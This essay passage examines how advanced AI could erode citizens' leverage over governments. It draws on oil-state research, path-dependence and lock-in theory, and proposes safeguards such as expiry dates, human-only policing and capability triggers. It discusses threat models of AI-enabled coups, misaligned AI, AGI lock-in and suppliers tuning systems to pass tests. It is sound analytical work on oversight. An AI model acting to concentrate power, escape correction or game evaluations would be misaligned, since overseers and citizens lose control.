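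The government could use the companies' taxes to pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who used to fund the government would now depend on it. Today the payslip error costs one of the agency's claimants £2,000 a year. If she had no prospect of a wage, the same error could leave her with nothing to live on while she appealed.

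Other remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state also gives more control to anyone who can shape their opinions.

A government that relies on human soldiers and police can't do too much harm to the communities they come from, because these forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Suppose an unlawful operation against protesters needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and warning a journalist. If they decide independently, at least one almost certainly will. If five technicians can run the operation with drones and automated surveillance, and each is as likely to refuse, the chance that anyone does drops to about 5%. AI might also predict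 a protest and let the government break it up before it grows. Soldiers have carried out massacres and overthrown elected governments, so human forces are an unreliable safeguard, but a ruler who needs them still has to persuade them.

People may become unable to use the law without AI. An official can read 100 pages of benefit rules in about three hours. If AI drafts and applies the rules, nobody has to keep them short, and they could grow to 10,000 pages, which would take an official about 300 hours to read. A claimant who was refused benefits would still have the right to challenge the decision, but only an AI system could tell her whether it was correct.

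All of this can happen without a plot or a hostile AI. Ministries automate to save money and keep up with other countries, and because software doesn't build its own power base as an ambitious official might. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting risk substantial but don't quantify it.

### Testing the comparison with oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments can also become rich without much help from their citizens. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and contracts, so people have less reason to demand a say and less power to force the ruler to give them one. Ross (2015) reviewed a debate that includes hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

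In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight fit the theory's prediction that democracy falls as resource income rises. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no harm to democracy from oil in statistical tests on a larger set of countries.

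Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two main criticisms. One is that looking at each of the 53 countries alone can miss harm done by oil. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while a similar state without oil rises from 20 to 50. The oil state's score alone suggests that oil did no harm, but the comparison suggests that oil held the country back by 20 points.

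The other criticism is that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil-funded governments. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and foreign companies generally kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it.

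The reply is convincing on the first point and fairly strong on the second. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change, and the size of the effect depends on when they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they assume 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. Six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 lie around the Persian Gulf, so the region's history may explain part of the gap.

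The evidence is weaker for countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross say that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies, and they think their own estimates are too low because they combine both kinds of country. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions. Norway has combined oil wealth with high growth and low inequality (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2011). Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts, despite a huge recent discovery there.

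Windfall revenue can still make a democratic government worse. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used a Brazilian rule under which federal payments to towns jump at certain population sizes. Towns on either side of a threshold should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them isolates the effect of the money. Larger payments led to more observed corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. In their VoxEU summary, *The political resource curse*, the researchers say public services may have improved at the same time, which could make the decline harder for voters to notice.

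If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it probably wouldn't turn a healthy democracy into a dictatorship by itself, but it could help a government stay in power after it had weakened elections. AI may also be more dangerous than oil. Oil revenue replaces the taxes that people pay, but the ruler still needs people to police the country and run its offices, and AI could do that work too.

If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, it matters who receives the profits from AI. Oil did little harm to democracy until governments collected most of the profits. A state that taxes AI companies heavily and decides who gets the proceeds would be more like an oil state than like a state whose citizens own the companies. Leaving the profits with a few companies would avoid that problem but let their owners become too powerful.

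### What the intelligence curse adds

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison from states to all powerful organisations. They argue that governments and companies that can get their work done by AI lose their reason to invest in people, a problem they call the "intelligence curse". For example, a company that trains beginners today because it will need experts later would have no reason to continue if AI could do the experts' work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that might eventually leave even rulers without control, while Drago and Laine are more concerned with what the owners of AI would do once they no longer needed anyone else.

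They doubt that good laws would last on their own, since the people who must maintain them would be losing their reason to. They therefore want to keep people useful for as long as possible, with tools that help workers instead of replacing them and models that small businesses can adapt using their own knowledge. They also want many people to own parts of the AI economy and have AI agents working for them by the time human work stops mattering much.

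This plan requires time for people to use their economic importance to secure something more lasting, and they may have much less time than the plan assumed. When Drago and Laine wrote, the trend suggested that AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability. On METR's newest trend, the best models would manage tasks of that length in about eight months, though only with a 50% success rate and on tasks that are tidier than most jobs.

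Drago and Laine also see a danger in some safety policies. After a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, a frightened public might accept a single authority in charge of all advanced AI. That authority would control most of what the economy depends on and would have little need for the public. Drago and Laine would rather make disasters less likely, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to repair insecure software, so that many people can safely keep access to AI. But if these defences came too late, wide access would also help the people most likely to cause a disaster.

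### Who would lose power, and whether anyone would stop it

In the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic whom commenters call Tom accepts that states may neglect people whose work they no longer need. Tom doubts that *everyone* would lose power, because if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Tom also argues that the leaders of the dominant countries and AI companies would stay in control unless their AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals they didn't want. Tom guesses that well-aligned AI leaving all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

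A small group could seize power in a coup by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials it would once have had to win over. Power could also become concentrated without a coup, as markets make the owners of AI richer and everyone else less useful. Tom worries more about coups because they would leave power in fewer hands.

Jan Kulveit replied under the post that holding an office or a fortune doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, while the person nominally in charge approves whatever the AI proposes. This applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to a head of state. Another commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like open conflict than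 slow drift, since Charles I was executed after resisting Parliament and James II was deposed.

Ordinary citizens lose about as much whether a dozen executives end up in control or nobody does, but the remedies differ. Making AI obey its owners more reliably helps prevent a drift out of human control that nobody wants, though it also makes a coup easier.

Tom also expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders and help them strike deals, which should be manageable if only a few dozen people have to agree. One commenter asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now. Tom accepted that advisers might not warn people clearly enough about a future that was survivable but much worse than it could have been. While trying to strengthen the opposing case, he added that people may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop selling truthful AI. One of the paper's authors pointed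 out that even well-informed leaders can fail to agree because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation.

A more basic objection is that handing decisions to AI can increase people's control. Someone facing 10,000 pages of rules gets closer to what she wants with a faithful adviser than she would alone. Tom thinks it could be a grave mistake to leave decisions to selfish and incompetent humans when a better, aligned system is available.

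Kulveit answered by asking whom the AI is aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the humans in office may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship. Tom asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit's two cases leave out AI that follows rules which several independent bodies must agree to change. The benefits agency and the tribunal control their system this way, so delegation doesn't have to put either a machine or one person in charge. This works only while the two bodies remain independent.

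Finally, Tom suggests that people could deal with a gradual loss as it happens. By then they would understand it better and have powerful AI to help, and they would have a strong motive if everybody stood to lose. It may therefore make sense to work first on dangers that would arrive suddenly. But a gradual loss would be harder to correct if losses in different systems reinforced each other, for example if a culture came to admire handing over power just when people most needed to resist it. One of the paper's authors accused Tom's economic argument of ignoring this kind of reinforcement.

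Waiting to respond to a loss is safe only if the loss leaves people able to act. Voters can reverse an unpopular tax at the next election, but they would find it much harder to bring back human police officers once an automated force could protect a government that refused to do so.

### Which remedies restore leverage

Citizens have leverage over a government if they can deprive it of something it needs by refusing to cooperate. A remedy can make citizens better off without giving them that leverage.

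| Remedy | Does it restore income? | Does it restore leverage? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI and payments to citizens | Yes | No, it makes people more dependent on the state | A government that cuts the payments |
| Shares in companies for everyone | Yes | Some, if owners control the votes | Confiscation, or bad investments |
| Citizens' ownership of compute | Yes, if they rent it out | Yes, if they can withhold it together | An operator who ignores them |
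| Tools that keep people productive | Yes | Yes, while they last | AI that no longer needs the worker |
| Legal limits on automating force | No | Yes | A foreign threat, or a government that breaks the law |
| AI representatives for citizens | No | No, but they help people use what leverage they have | A supplier or government that changes them |
| Measures of human influence | No | No, but they give a warning | Officials who manipulate the figures |

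*Broad ownership* is meant to avoid the dependence that yearly payments create. Tom suggests that the state tax AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, £200,000 would pay £10,000 a year without any further decision by the government. But property is secure only while the state protects it, and when human work has no value, someone who loses her savings can't work for a living instead.

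People might also own assets that give them little power as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on Tom's post said that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Drago and Laine propose banning AI systems from owning assets, which would keep the income legally in human hands but wouldn't spread it. Even with equal shares, people would have little leverage if one public fund cast all their votes, because whoever appointed its managers would control much of the economy.

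*Ownership of compute* could give citizens more leverage, because the state and the AI companies can't operate without compute. Suppose citizens together owned a third of a country's AI chips and leased them out for a year at a time. If they all refused to renew, the users would lose a third of their capacity. One person's refusal would achieve nothing, so the owners would need something like a trade union. They would also need control of the hardware, since a certificate of ownership is useless if the data centre's operator can keep the machines running after the owners refuse to renew.

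*Limits on automating force* protect against a coup as well as a gradual loss of citizens' influence. A law could require human officers to make every arrest, and require several commanders who don't answer to each other to approve any large operation against people at home. Policing would cost more, and citizens would still face the prejudice and mistakes of human officers. Countries will find it harder to limit automation in their armies, because a rival might automate first, so the law would also have to keep automated military units out of domestic policing. A government willing to break the law could ignore these limits unless the equipment is also built so that it won't work without the required people.

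Elsewhere in government, too, jobs reserved for people give them leverage only over work that can't continue without them. The benefits agency's officials could stop all fraud penalties by refusing to sign them, because no penalty takes effect without a signature, but they couldn't stop the system from granting routine claims.

AI representatives could read the 10,000 pages, tell the claimant that her claim was wrongly refused, and find the other 3,000 people with the same complaint. Kulveit and colleagues want such representatives to help people keep up with faster institutions, and Tom thinks they could fix many of the problems with oversight. But a government that doesn't need these claimants can ignore even a good argument unless a court can make it respond. If one supplier provides both the agency's system and the claimants' representatives, a single update could also weaken both the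 agency's decisions and the claimants' challenges to them.

*Measures of human influence* would show whether citizens are losing leverage over their government. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. A government could also publish how much revenue it would lose if everyone stopped working and spending for a month. In the imagined country, that figure falls from 6.7% of a year's revenue to 0.4%, even though total revenue has doubled and the public finances look healthier than ever. Governments could also publish the minimum number of people needed to carry out a large police operation.

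Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more benefits a limit rules out, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that forgo those benefits may fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment altogether. A temporary limit can still be worthwhile. If a limit on automated policing held for twenty years, every election in that time would take place under a government that needed human officers to stay in power.

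## Deciding which institutional choices to make first

Keeping policing human for twenty years would give a country time to decide, but if its government automated everything else in those years, choosing differently might no longer be feasible. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices change which later choices are likely or feasible. The extreme case is lock-in, a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even if a better one is known. The benefits agency can't settle every question before it switches its system on, so it needs to know which choices will soon become hard to reverse and which can wait.

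### Why early choices get harder to reverse

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events can commit a whole economy to a technology that isn't necessarily the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies the argument to government. It takes four mechanisms from Arthur, all of which could operate at the agency.

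Set-up costs can make it uneconomic to replace a system. Suppose the agency spends £2 million connecting its system to its records and payments. A rival product would save £40,000 a year but cost another £2 million to connect, so the switch would take fifty years to pay for itself.

After a year of using an AI system, officials have learned which of its drafts to distrust, and the supplier has learned the agency's unusual cases. An agency that switched to a new system would start without either advantage.

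*Coordination.* When the tax office and the tribunal adapt their software to the agency's data format, the format becomes more useful to the next body that connects. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes the same process with railway track gauges. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting equipment.

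If young people expect software to take over claims work, they train for something else. The agency then can't recruit and has to automate.

Pierson adds that people who gain political authority from an arrangement can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage may grow until nobody bothers to oppose them openly. Suppose a digital office wins the power to approve automation across government, writes the approval criteria and hires most of the people who understand them. Five years later there may be no objections, because nobody outside the office knows enough to raise one.

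Pierson points out that trained staff and working connections keep producing benefits, so economists' usual advice to ignore money already spent doesn't address the problem. Keeping an existing arrangement can be the sensible choice every year, even if the whole series of choices has led to a bad outcome.

### What an urn shows about timing

Suppose government agencies can adopt either of two arrangements. Under A, officials decide with advice from AI. Under B, the AI decides and officials hear challenges to its decisions. We can model the agencies' choices with an urn that starts with one ball for each arrangement. Each agency in turn draws a ball at random, adopts that arrangement, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

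In this model, the expected final share of each arrangement always equals its present share. If the first agency draws A, that share is 2/3 for A, and if it draws B, it is 1/3. One agency's choice therefore makes a difference of a third. The nth choice makes a difference of

1/(n + 2)

which is about 8% for the tenth agency and 1% for the hundredth.

Suppose a minister wants to raise A's expected share from a half to two-thirds. At the start she has to persuade one agency, but after 100 agencies have split evenly she has to persuade the next 51 in a row.

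Early accidents cancel out in many random processes, but *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur) showed that they may not when each adoption of an option makes the next more likely. In the simple urn, every final split from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the outset, so the government will probably end up with a mixture. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes a stronger version in which one arrangement's share is certain to approach 100%, but nobody can predict which one. That can happen if adopters favour the majority by more than its share, so that a lead of two balls to one might give A an 80% chance of the next draw instead of 67%. Shared data formats and joint purchasing would push government towards this stronger version.

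The urn captures the importance of timing and chance, and the way shares settle down. But it makes institutions look more rigid than they are. Agencies look at results as well as at each other, and they can abandon an arrangement, whereas no ball ever leaves the urn. A legislature can also move everyone at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to metric units, though he thinks it was feasible because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination. The urn also leaves out power, such as a digital office's ability to rig later choices through its control over approvals.

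### Whether bad choices really survive

David's 1985 article made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars jamming, and Remington's mechanics more or less finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival manufacturers then found other ways to prevent jams, and some sold a layout whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

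But typists developed touch typing on Remington's layout. Offices then bought the machines typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change their keys more easily than typists could change their habits, so by about 1905 Remington's main rivals were offering QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had settled on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's alternative layout supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

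Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account in Reason, examines the Navy report, in which the speed of 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout rose by 75%, against 28% for 18 typists given more training on QWERTY. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while it averaged the QWERTY group's first four and last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Another researcher reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

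A more careful study in the 1950s, for the General Services Administration, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practising on QWERTY. The study was small, and its subjects already knew QWERTY, so their trouble in switching is partly what David's theory predicts. The results are weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. QWERTY is a good example of a choice that persisted, but anyone who claims that it did great harm needs better evidence than the Navy report.

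Video recorders even suggest that a head start can be worth little. Liebowitz and Margolis write in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. Rival VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold Betamax within months of their launch.

The same article separates three claims that people often confuse. A choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it may be an avoidable error, where people knew of a better option that was worth choosing but didn't choose it. Suppose the agency picks one of two data formats. If both are equally good, keeping the chosen one does no harm. If it can't record irregular income and nobody foresaw the need, the agency was unlucky. If a mediator warned the director about the problem before the launch, the agency made an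 avoidable error.

Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors rarely persist in markets. They examine a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gains 10 from one technology and 4 from another. On one reading of the figures, the second is better for everyone once more than thirty people use it. If adopters foresee this, they will choose the second technology from the start. Otherwise, its owner has reason to subsidise the first users and recover the money later.

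Pierson replies that this remedy hardly exists in politics, because nobody can patent an institution and profit from its success. A poor agency also doesn't lose its claimants to a better one. Voters struggle to trace a bad result to its cause, and politicians bear the burden of a change now while their successors get the benefit. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the pension system's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers also deliberately make rules hard to change, to bind their rivals.

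Pierson seems right about this. A supplier that owns a closed data format can give the first agencies a discount and earn it back once everyone depends on the format. Nobody owns an open format, so no company has the same reason to subsidise it, even if it would serve the government better. The finance ministry would have to pay the first users itself.

### How American employers came to provide health insurance

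During the Second World War, the US government limited wages but let employers offer health insurance, so firms short of workers offered it to attract them. In 1954 Congress confirmed that employees would pay no income tax on their employers' contributions. Unions bargained for better plans, insurers built their business around large employers, and workers came to expect a job to come with health insurance.

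Few people designing a system today would tie health insurance to employment, since someone who loses their job may lose their coverage when they most need it. But by the time this was obvious, the arrangement had powerful defenders. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on the most expensive employer plans. Unions and employers, who often disagree, both fought it. Congress delayed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before it took effect.

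Employer plans were already spreading before the wartime rule, so the rule wasn't the only cause. It also wasn't clearly an avoidable error, since the officials who wrote it were trying to control inflation and could hardly have foreseen its effect on health care. Keeping the arrangement in later decades is harder to excuse because its drawbacks were well known by then, but every year more people had something to lose from a change.

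Persistence of this kind is common among organisations that succeed early. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or 0.5% if they admitted only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least 50 years. The study included only associations that had grown large, so it can't show how often young ones disappear.

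### Which of the agency's choices harden first

The agency should settle a choice early if it will soon become hard to reverse. The ratings below are judgements based on the mechanisms above, not measurements.

| Priority | Choice | What hardens it | How soon | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who may authorise automation | Those with the power use it to keep it | From the first approval | Very high |
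| 2 | Staffing | Experienced officials leave without training successors | Two to five years | Very high |
| 3 | Data standards | Each new body that connects | One to three years | High, and rising |
| 4 | Supplier contracts | Set-up costs and learning | At the first renewal | Moderate, if the agency keeps its staff and data |
| 5 | Legal definitions | Courts and later laws reuse the words | Five years or more | High |
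| 6 | Liability | Contracts and insurance build on the rule | Several years | Moderate |

*Authorisation* comes first because it influences all the other choices and is easy to share at the start. Before the first approval, a legislature can require the consent of both the agency and the tribunal. Later, the legislature would have to make the digital office give up a power it already uses, and the office would have the staff and technical knowledge to resist.

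*Staffing* is the choice an agency is most likely to make without noticing, by leaving posts empty. This choice is hard to reverse, because a law can restore a power in a day but can't replace ten years of lost experience.

*Data standards* become more expensive to change with every connection. Five public bodies that all exchange data directly with each other have 10 links, and twenty have 190. At £20,000 a link, changing the format would cost £200,000 for five bodies and £3.8 million for twenty. A central exchange would need far fewer links, but every body would depend on whoever ran it.

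*Supplier contracts* are easier to leave than an informal dependence because they have an end date, even though their fixed terms and penalties make them look like the most binding commitment. The danger comes when they are combined with other changes. Pierson draws on Douglass North's argument that institutions reinforce each other, so a whole set can be far harder to change than any one of them. An agency can leave a two-year contract if it still has its officials and can read its own data, but if it has lost both, it will probably renew on whatever terms the supplier offers.

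*Legal definitions* become fixed slowly but can last for decades. The EU's 1995 data protection directive covered decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The GDPR kept that word in 2016, and Britain kept it in 2025 despite the objections.

*Liability* can wait a little longer, because a legislature can change who pays for future harm at any time. But the first contract needs care, because if it excuses the supplier from paying for wrongful refusals, other agencies will copy the clause and suppliers will set their prices assuming it will stay.

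### Arguments for lock-in that lasts

All these choices could still be reversed, though with some difficulty. That may change once AGI is invented. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that people could then preserve a detailed statement of almost any values without loss. They could also build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

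Part of the argument is that past regimes ended through causes such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change that favoured new values. An AI system doesn't have to age, and an institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

The philosopher William MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which will eventually set. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this could happen if decision-makers wrote a constitution, trained an AGI to understand and enforce it, and gave the AGI enough power to do so. The essay also lists other possible causes, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. It does not express much confidence that any of this will happen, but argues that it is likely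 enough to make preparing for it very valuable.

There are good reasons for doubt. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. If an AI system's goals aren't separate from the rest of what it knows, learning may change them, and a perfect copy of the original text won't prevent that. Faithful interpreters could also disagree about how the text applies to situations its writers never imagined. And we can't use the historical record to test a prediction about millions of years.

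Bullock and colleagues describe liberal institutions as the product of a particular history and particular technologies, with no guarantee that they will survive when the technology changes.

Even without knowing whether lock-in is possible, a government can refuse to let any AI system enforce rules that people have no practical way to amend, including the rules about who may change the system. This precaution sacrifices little if lock-in is impossible and matters a great deal if it is possible.

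### The danger of deciding too early

Deciding early also has a risk, because early rules are based on guesses. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive.

The agency's review of decisions shows how an early rule can go wrong. When the system still made many mistakes, a legislature might reasonably have passed a permanent law requiring officials to review every draft. Once the system improved, the same officials following that law would have added more errors than they removed. By then, the officials' union and the firms that train reviewers might have been defending the law.

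Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that remain easy to correct. The data standard shows what that is worth. Suppose the agency has a 60% chance of choosing the right format. If all twenty bodies adopt it at once, the expected cost of correcting a mistake is

0.4 × £3.8 million = £1.52 million

If five bodies try it first, and the trial reveals any mistake, the expected cost is

0.4 × £200,000 = £80,000

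The trial is worthwhile if delaying the other fifteen costs less than £1.44 million. If the trial would miss half of the mistakes, that figure drops to £720,000.

These calculations apply to choices where more evidence is coming. Who may authorise automation isn't mainly a question of evidence, and waiting only gives those who hold that power time to entrench themselves. The legislature should therefore settle early who decides and how they can reverse their decisions, and leave more of the content of those decisions open.

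### Pilots, expiry dates, reviews and triggers

A *pilot* limits how many people a mistake can harm and how many public bodies come to depend on the system. It is only a test if the agency has said in advance what result would end it. Pilots also tend to attract keen staff and extra attention from the supplier, so the results may be better than the system would achieve in ordinary use. If the agency dismisses officials during the pilot because it expects success, it has already made the decision the pilot was supposed to inform.

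Ending a programme normally takes a majority, so its defenders only have to block the change. If the programme has an *expiry date*, its defenders need a majority to renew it.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. By contrast, the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew the ten-year law. Texas has set end dates for most of its state agencies since the late 1970s, and its legislature has abolished dozens but kept most, often with changes. These examples suggest that an expiry date gives opponents an opportunity to end a programme, which they can use only if they are organised and ending it is practical. We can't use the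 examples to estimate how often expiry dates would end the use of AI systems.

An agency can stop using an AI system only if it has another way to do the work. Without one, a legislature will renew even a flawed system. The renewal decision should therefore be due well before the contract ends, so that the agency has time to train staff or find another supplier.

*Scheduled reviews* let the arrangement continue while someone examines it, which avoids a sudden stop but also makes the reviews easy to ignore. A review has more force if an outside body writes it and the legislature must vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.

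Fixed review dates also suit AI poorly. If METR's newest trend continued, the length of tasks AI can manage would grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. A law reviewed every three years could apply for most of that time to systems its drafters had never seen.

A *trigger tied to measured capability* starts a review when the AI system reaches a set level of performance. For example, it could require the agency to reconsider its review rules whenever a new version of the system makes no mistakes on 300 blind test files. The test has to resemble the agency's real work, and the supplier must not see the files beforehand, or it may tune the system to pass. If the system passes, the agency and the tribunal should decide how to respond, and the system should never gain wider authority automatically.

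Permission to automate decisions on claims should expire unless the legislature renews it, while a claimant's right to have a person decide a refused claim again should last until the legislature votes to remove it. Suppose a law grants both the permission and the right. If both end after three years, legislative deadlock ends the safeguard along with the automation. If only the safeguard has an end date, the agency can get rid of it by waiting.
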